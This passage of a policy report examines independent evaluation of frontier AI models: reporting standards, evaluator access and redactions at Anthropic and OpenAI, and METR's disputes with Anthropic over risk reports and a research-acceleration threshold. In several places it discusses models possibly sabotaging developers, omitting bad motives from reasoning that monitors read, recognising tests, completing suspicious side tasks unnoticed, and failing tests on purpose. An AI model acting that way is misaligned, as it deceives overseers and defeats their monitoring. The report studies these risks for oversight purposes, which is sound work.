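If details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends showing them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues (2025) used the STREAM checklist to compare OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports on three models. Applying the checklist would also reveal the gap that METR found in the gpt-oss tests, because it calls for reports to state which results would count as dangerous.

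Developers may not agree to publish this much. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes publishing a study's main findings and limitations but sharing in-depth methods and fully specified threat models only among trusted networks. Withholding details is reasonable for an account of how to make a weapon, but much less so for the number of runs or how testers chose the human baseline.

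STREAM covers the report, while another standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, developed AEF-1. SecureBio says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods, controlling the analysis and refusing funding that depends on the results. It also says it discloses which versions of a model it could test and reports when its access was too limited. In the gpt-oss review, by contrast, OpenAI chose the methods and decided which recommendations METR could make. Because evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, it would be more convincing if an accreditor checked compliance, as happens with testing laboratories.

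An independent evaluator can still write a bad test and report it in full. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, deals more directly with design. It explains how evaluators can choose a test that fits their purpose, experiment with ways to draw out a model's abilities, and run and debug the test. It covers only automatically graded tests, so it leaves out many of the judgment tasks that METR now wants to use.

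### What one biology test measured

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) proposes that readers of any AI evaluation ask what the test measured and what claims that supports. TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss, is a good case for applying these questions.

Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, changing any that came from published sources. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. For each question, they introduced a mistake and described the failed result. Models had to give short written answers to the 156 questions. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Every model, including the retrained gpt-oss, scored below it.

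The test measured how well models could explain planted errors in unpublished written procedures. It supports the claim that, with the tools and training OpenAI used, none of these models matched the best few of 12 experts. It doesn't show that the models were worse than a typical expert, because a model scoring just under the threshold could still have beaten nine of the 12.

The result also provides little evidence about whether gpt-oss would help a novice make a weapon. A novice needs only enough help to get past the next failure, which a model could give without outperforming an expert. But the novice would also have to notice what had gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand, and the test measured none of these skills. A controlled trial in which novices try to fix a harmless experiment that keeps failing would give better evidence.

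## Access to company data and control over publication

An evaluator can design its own tests and still depend on the developer for everything it runs them on. To control an evaluation, it must be able to choose what to examine, notice when something is missing, and publish enough for outsiders to follow its reasoning. By late 2026 some developers had agreed to much of this, but only through promises and short-term contracts that they could later drop.

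### What each kind of access reveals

Evaluators need no permission to test a model that is already on the market. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. It wrote the other three without any company's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone can download. Testing a released model shows what customers and attackers can get from it, but comes too late to affect its release. It also can't cover the stronger models that a company keeps for its own staff.

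Early access lets an evaluator find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, though the evaluator may have little time for its own tests. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release and could read the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on its earlier work and on material from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator that works from a company's own scores can check whether the company's conclusions follow from them, but not whether the company ran the tests well or left some out.

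Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, can show when a behaviour first appeared and so help identify its cause. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how closely a company monitors its models and how it responds to trouble, which no test of a model will reveal.

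A model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether the model failed a test on purpose. Developers often show customers only a summary of that reasoning, so an evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to read all of it.

Internal documents let an evaluator compare a company's public statements with what its staff have written privately. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have assumed a much smaller speedup. An evaluator with the full text can also judge the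 company's redactions. METR (2026) read the complete version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

Interviews help an evaluator interpret documents. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. An evaluator that had seen only figures on AI use might have attributed all of that progress to AI.

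When an evaluator asks for a document or an interview, the developer learns what the evaluator is looking for and decides what to provide. An evaluator with an account on the developer's systems can search for itself. It could compare records of computer use with the training runs the developer has disclosed, much as TÜV's auditors could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its implant production. A large gap would point to an undisclosed run. A process steward probably needs this kind of access most, because without it the steward can't tell whether its evidence is complete.

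### Who can block, cut or delay a report

An evaluator's access to company data is of limited use to the public if the developer controls what the evaluator may say afterwards. Under some of its earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. The process for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation was still similar. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text for the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model.

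Three arrangements from 2026 gave evaluators more freedom. The table compares their terms, as METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have described them.

| Term | METR's pilot with four companies, February to March | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's four assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The best internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about their abilities, use and monitoring | Employee-like access for six people | Whatever each agreed project needs, such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
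| Veto or delay | No veto over the joint report; companies saw a draft a week ahead | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Each company approved any non-public information about itself | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Ending | A company could leave unannounced until it approved information for the report | "Ongoing", but voluntary | Short pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |

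Companies could leave the spring pilot silently, which made it easier for them to join but could have biased the result. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it had taken part, so they can't rule out that a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

METR acknowledged other compromises. It pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said its work relies on good relationships with them. By contrast, NIST can name every vendor in its face recognition tests because vendors want a place in its rankings. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies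 must disclose.

Anthropic's October terms do not apply to all its evaluators. METR gets company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. When a company says that independent evaluators have examined a model, readers therefore learn little unless the company also names the evaluators and describes their terms.

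OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed in advance. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, but it would need a new agreement to follow up a finding in another run. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but agrees with the critics that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. But a narrow scope makes it easier for the company to protect its secrets, and gives a small team a better chance of finishing its work in a few months.

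Goodfire's project is less of an outside check than the other three. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, and the project's primary audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

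Under an unusual OpenAI rule, Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. This could stop an assessor from presenting an employee's guess as a fact about the company, but it could also keep an accurate warning out of a report if no document confirms it. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI more reason not to refuse. Apollo can also explain the effect of any redactions. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the pilot.

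OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but many unfavourable findings will also contain confidential details. For example, if Apollo found that a particular training method had rewarded deception, OpenAI could object to naming the method without objecting to the finding. Readers would then see the conclusion without the details that support it.

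A developer can also refuse access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The White House asked US developers that month to withhold new models from the institute. A developer may therefore withdraw access for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's work.

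### The assessment of faster research at Anthropic

The largest test of these arrangements so far came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, progress could become so fast that outsiders have little time to respond to a new danger.

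METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the company announced the October arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

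Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this figure was also substantially uncertain.

Some of the supporting evidence is public. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only some of the uncertainty, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Possible reasons for the lower figure are that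 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

From these figures alone, a reader could believe either that progress has hardly sped up or that it has nearly tripled. METR's conclusion also drew on other evidence, but METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could still state those conclusions freely.

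Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This right could cover most of the report, because nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

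Because of the redactions, readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment. Suppose two people have studied the public figures and both think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. One thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not, so METR's conclusion should raise her estimate to 80%. The other trusts METR less and puts those chances at 60% and 40%, so his estimate should rise only to 60%. Their remaining disagreement is about METR's reliability, and nothing in the published report can resolve it. If they could see the redacted evidence, they could instead debate what it shows about Anthropic's progress.

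When a developer removes an evaluator's findings but leaves its conclusion, readers receive something much closer to a verdict, so the evaluator can't limit itself to running the evaluation even if it wants to. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

People outside the project have had to guess what was redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could help show whether the acceleration will continue. He takes METR to imply that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR describes the redacted evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

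Even most METR staff may have no more access to the unredacted report than the public does. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, but she had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. News coverage was less careful about such distinctions. The summary of a report by AP (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the limitation to well-specified tasks.

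Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions. Brinsa quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a report that helped competitors speed up would worsen the problem it described. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

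Anthropic could recover some of the lost evidence by publishing the details once they are too old to help a competitor, just as sponsors are expected to publish a drug trial's results after it ends. It could also give a second evaluator the same material and let that evaluator report whether it agrees with METR, as in the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on one team.

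### Parliament's request for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the redacted information because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

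Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep information from the public does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee that has to scrutinise the risks. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is strong because Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, who wouldn't see a document that a committee reads in private unless somebody leaked it. The company has already accepted a similar risk with METR. But a committee of politicians may lack the expertise to interpret training data, so it would probably need technical advisers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A short, supervised reading with advisers acceptable to both the company and the committee might meet most of the concerns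 on each side.

Commons committees can formally call for documents but have few practical ways to enforce a demand, especially against a foreign company. The US Congress has stronger powers over a company based in California. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask to see the whole report.

### Whether access makes an evaluator a real check

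A common objection, summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that an evaluator can have office space and system access at a company and still tell the public little, because it examined the wrong records, lacked the skill to interpret them, or could not publish what it found. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the question because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

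The November assessment partly supports this objection, because METR had access and readers didn't see most of the evidence. But access also gave METR evidence that outsiders could not have obtained. Anyone who looked only at released models could not rule out that Anthropic's recent progress was one large jump with its Mythos model. METR could add unreleased models to the trend, and Mowshowitz thinks they make the single-jump explanation untenable.

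Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. He wrote in mid-September, after Amodei's pledge but before METR's team had moved in. He says that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and that METR has too few people and is too close to the company. As evidence of this closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

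METR discloses these ties, which lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them. Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified people, because most of them know somebody at a leading developer. Drug regulators have accepted a similar compromise for trial monitoring committees. But committee members usually have other work, whereas METR's main work depends on continued cooperation from a handful of companies. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which other industries use to stop inspectors from moving straight into jobs with the companies they inspected.

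METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so a developer can't punish it by cancelling a fee, as Enron could have punished Arthur Andersen. Companies do give it free access and tokens, the credit needed to run their models. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used these mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate and should not depend on them financially or operationally. METR seems to be financially independent. Its operational independence is less clear, because Anthropic supplies the equipment, the workspace and all the data.

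Gyges is probably right about staffing too, at least if the job is to watch the whole company. Six people can investigate a few questions in depth, but they can't follow every training run. They would have to take samples, as financial auditors do, and choose them without the company's help.

His point about revocable authority is the hardest to answer. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, it could not withdraw the reports METR had already published, and people would notice that a widely announced commitment had lapsed. That is better than an arrangement Anthropic could end unnoticed, but ending it would still damage only the company's reputation, while a bank that threw out its supervisors would be breaking the law. Only legislation could give an AI evaluator comparable protection.

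Gyges also suspects that the arrangement is an attempt to evade real oversight. The November assessment doesn't support that suspicion, but it isn't strong evidence against it. Amodei had already warned in September about AI speeding up AI research and called for companies to slow down, so METR's conclusion matched the company's public position. A better test will come when an evaluator reaches a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes and wants to publish evidence that would hurt Anthropic's business.

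Evaluators who interview staff also depend on those staff feeling safe to talk. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may give short answers or avoid the evaluator, which would have no way to measure what it had missed. OpenAI's November rule on attestation covers what assessors may publish from conversations with staff. Employees also need to know what they may say in those conversations. A developer could list in writing the subjects they may discuss and promise that nobody will be disciplined for answering the evaluator's questions about those subjects in good faith.

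## When evaluator and developer disagree

An evaluator with good access and the freedom to publish may still disagree with the developer about what the evidence shows. METR, for example, reviewed four Anthropic risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, the last in two parts. It agreed every time with Anthropic's conclusion about the size of the risk, but it objected to much of the reasoning. By the end, the two organisations disagreed over whether Anthropic's models had reached a warning threshold the company had set for itself.

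| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion | METR's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | The models might act on bad motives without writing them down |
| March 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Opus 4.6 may recognise the tests, and little evidence limits what it can do |
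| May 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Agreed, as a best guess | Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low, and the models have not met the warning threshold | Agreed about the risk, but not about the threshold | AI may already have doubled the pace of research |

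### Corrections before publication

The first review covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage undetected and probably had no consistent dangerous goals. METR mostly accepted this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main concern was that training could have taught the model to leave bad motives out of its written reasoning, where monitors would look for them.

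Anthropic at first told METR that training put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer that accepted the first answer would have endorsed a mistaken assumption. But METR still depended on Anthropic to search its own records and managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

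An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems, which made the report better. The published review included both totals but did not list the removed issues, so readers could not tell which ones Anthropic had fixed and which METR had dropped for other reasons.

Little depended on the outcome. Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, because Opus 4 had not reached the level at which the policy would require such an argument. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern the reviewers had raised, and wrote that more time could have resolved some of the disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus, which was sensible for a trial run but would be a poor way to handle a dispute on which a release depended.

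By March 2026, METR had found a way to preserve the original criticism. It reviewed both Anthropic's first published version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and a revised draft, released the two reviews together, and recommended the first review to readers. Outsiders can compare the reviews to see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also marked the points on which private correspondence had changed METR's views. One concerned a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. If Anthropic had corrected the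 number in private and METR had then deleted its objection, readers would not have learned of METR's increased concern about the other experiments.

### What a survey of 16 employees could show

The May 2026 review concerned the risk that a model might automate research and development, including research on AI itself. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

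METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lets readers separate three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a company's facts are right, whether it argues well from them, and whether its conclusion is true. A company can argue badly from correct facts and still reach a true conclusion.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, which was a factual error. Five of them had first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five, and said afterwards that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people gave the lowest answer after the follow-up and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct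 the error.

A correction wasn't enough to make the argument support the conclusion. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 15 people had privately put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 30% chance is far from "very low".

The survey also invited reassuring answers. Its title named the danger level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and in the key table Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers suggested more risk. If some employees had overestimated the model and others had underestimated it, Anthropic would have caught only the overestimates. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed employees hard in these follow-ups, but it saw only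 summaries of the conversations.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company claimed that a model unable to automate research fully could not pose this risk. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments and writing all the code, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that those fields would be automated later.

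METR thought the conclusion was right because its own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

A headline reading only "METR agrees" would therefore have been true but badly misleading. A financial auditor might have put such a reservation in a qualified opinion, but AI evaluators have no standard format for it, so readers have to find it in the text.

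The evidence that persuaded METR, months of uneventful public use, also can't justify a release because it doesn't exist until afterward. The March review had relied on the same kind of evidence, since METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use and no major incidents. Relying on public use works for a model that turns out to be harmless, but it would not help with a model that only the company's staff use, or with one whose first serious failure is a catastrophe. A developer that repeated the May argument for a much stronger model would have the same weak case, without a record of uneventful use to support it.

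METR again published an original and an updated review, but the updated one gave Anthropic credit in advance for corrections that METR expected it to make. METR promised another update if the actual changes affected its opinion, which kept pressure on Anthropic to make the expected corrections. A stricter rule would withhold the second review until the developer had published its corrected report.

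### The August 2026 ratings

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models had become too capable for its best tests. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products.

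Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That conclusion therefore has to be checked again whenever the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

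The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The confidential evidence weakened part of Anthropic's case, and the public knows this only because the reviewers could say so.

The disagreement in the November review was about an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises it as two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect its models' abilities to be improving twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

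Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had the private version of the report, used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

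Only Anthropic could officially declare that its threshold for automated AI research had been crossed. The company had written the threshold, measured progress against it, and interpreted the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists revised wording for the threshold among the policy changes made since the previous report. METR could publish its opinion and say which parts depended on redacted evidence, but that opinion had no effect under the policy.

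Anthropic commented on the threshold again in the filing it made before selling shares to the public. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it already, quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the company had a stronger legal reason to be careful with investors than with the people who might bear the risk.

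### No arbiter, deadline or consequence

METR and Anthropic had no agreed arbiter to decide whether an estimate of 1.97, with a wide margin of error, counts as "twice as fast". An arbiter would also have needed precise claims to judge. Cotra observes that AI companies don't usually make structured safety claims that others can cleanly verify or refute. In METR's account of the February report, for example, Anthropic called the same risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. Unless the company attaches numbers or conditions to such words, two people can accept the same label while having different levels of risk in mind.

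There was no deadline for an answer either. METR published its view of the threshold 83 days after Anthropic's report came out and 113 days after the date the report covered. By then METR had examined a newer model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Much of the delay was useful, because METR spent it gathering evidence inside the company, but a dispute about a warning can use up the time the warning was supposed to give people to act. The argument between AstraZeneca and its monitoring committee ended within days largely because a newer count of cases was already due.

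The most serious gap was that Anthropic did not have to do anything in particular if METR was right. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the current version of Anthropic's policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. This is reasonable, because the company wrote the policy before it knew much about the technology, and a rigid rule could force a pause for a bad reason. But with so much flexibility, Anthropic could have accepted METR's whole argument and continued as before.

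### A procedure for settling disputes

The two sides should agree on a procedure before the assessment begins, when neither knows which of them it will favour. It could have five steps and take six weeks at most:

1. Factual check, one week. The evaluator sends its draft to the developer, which may correct facts and must supply evidence for each correction. The evaluator publishes a list of the changes it made. The check guards against honest mistakes, and the list guards against a negotiation over the conclusions that readers never hear about.
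2. Written reply, one week. The developer accepts or rejects each remaining criticism and gives reasons. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes without the reply. This guards against delay, and against a company saying that it disagrees with "some" criticisms without naming them.
3. Re-test by a second evaluator, two weeks. A team that neither side chose alone gets the same data and analyses the disputed result before it sees the first team's answer. This guards against errors by the first evaluator and makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a finding as one group's opinion.
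4. Published dissent, one week. Anyone who still disagrees, including members of the evaluator's own team, publishes a short statement of their estimate, their reasons and what would change their mind. They also say which redacted evidence matters. This guards against a joint text so vague that everybody can sign it.
5. Referral to the decision-holder, one week. A named person or board receives the whole file and must publish a decision with reasons. This guards against a careful report to which nobody responds.

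The procedure also needs a default rule for what the developer must do until the dispute is resolved. A developer that can proceed as though the threshold had not been crossed benefits from prolonging the dispute, while having to take the precautions attached to the threshold in the meantime gives it a reason to respond quickly.

Smaller disputes would usually end early. The miscounted survey response needed only the first step. The complaint that "<50%" was too wide a category would probably have ended at the second step, with a better survey. A re-test is worth doing only when more analysis could change the answer.

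### The threshold dispute under this procedure

The factual check would have found little to correct in the November threshold case. Neither side disputed the figures in the private report, where Anthropic put the speedup just below two but allowed that it might be higher. With one sentence about this in a published list of agreed facts, readers could have learned in the first week that the two organisations were much closer than "not yet by a factor of 2" suggested.

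The written reply would have helped most, because much of the disagreement was about what the rule meant. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, whereas METR's main estimate compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress had been 20% quicker than that average, METR's estimate that one index of progress had sped up 1.9 times would fall to 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, well short of the threshold. Brinsa mentions a related problem, that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was.

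The condition about AI is ambiguous too. METR's subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. A strict reader might say that AI had therefore not doubled the pace, while another might say that the pace had doubled and AI was the main cause. More data can't settle which reading is right. Anthropic wrote the rule, so it should have had to specify which reading it was using, preferably before anyone measured progress.

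A second evaluator could have helped with the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the data raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The second team would therefore have needed the scores of unreleased models, and it should have recorded which models it would include before seeing how they changed the estimate. It should also have given little weight to how productive employees felt. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it had also distrusted the survey that pointed the other way in May.

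The re-test could not have shown whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03, because the uncertainty in every available method is many times larger than that difference. An honest second team would probably have reported that it could not tell whether the threshold had been crossed. This would still have been useful, because it would have shown that neither side could justify a confident answer.

METR's "plausible" and Anthropic's "not yet" could each cover a wide range of beliefs, and the two may be closer than they sound. Suppose METR had put the chance that the models had crossed the threshold at 50% and Anthropic had put it at 30%. Whether that difference matters depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose it is for deciding when to take precautions, and that taking them unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm while failing to take them after a real crossing does 10. If *p* is the probability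 of a crossing, taking the precautions is better on average whenever 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). Both estimates would be far above that, so METR and Anthropic could agree to take the precautions while still disagreeing about the speedup.

If an unnecessary pause would do as much harm as a missed crossing, however, the developer should act only when *p* is above 50%, and the dispute would matter again. Developers might also respond to a cautious default by writing thresholds that are harder to reach. They could therefore begin minor precautions, such as closer monitoring and an extra report, as soon as a crossing is plausible, and reserve more disruptive ones for stronger evidence.

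The file would finally go to Anthropic, which makes the decision in this case. Its board could read METR's dissent and still decide, without breaking any rule, that the company had not crossed its own threshold. But the board would have to choose an interpretation of the two conditions, publish its reasons by a fixed date, and apply the same interpretation to the next model, even if it was less convenient then.

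## Who should make the risk judgment

Anthropic made the final decision in its dispute with METR because it had written the threshold and nobody else had the power to apply it. A legislature could leave such judgments to developers or assign them to a regulator, government-licensed private verifiers, or the evaluators that run the tests. California and New York have left them to developers. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed assigning them to regulators or licensed verifiers, and some evaluators have begun to judge risk although no law requires them to.

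### The developer judges and discloses

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say what part outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It has no power to block a release over a disagreement with the developer's assessment.

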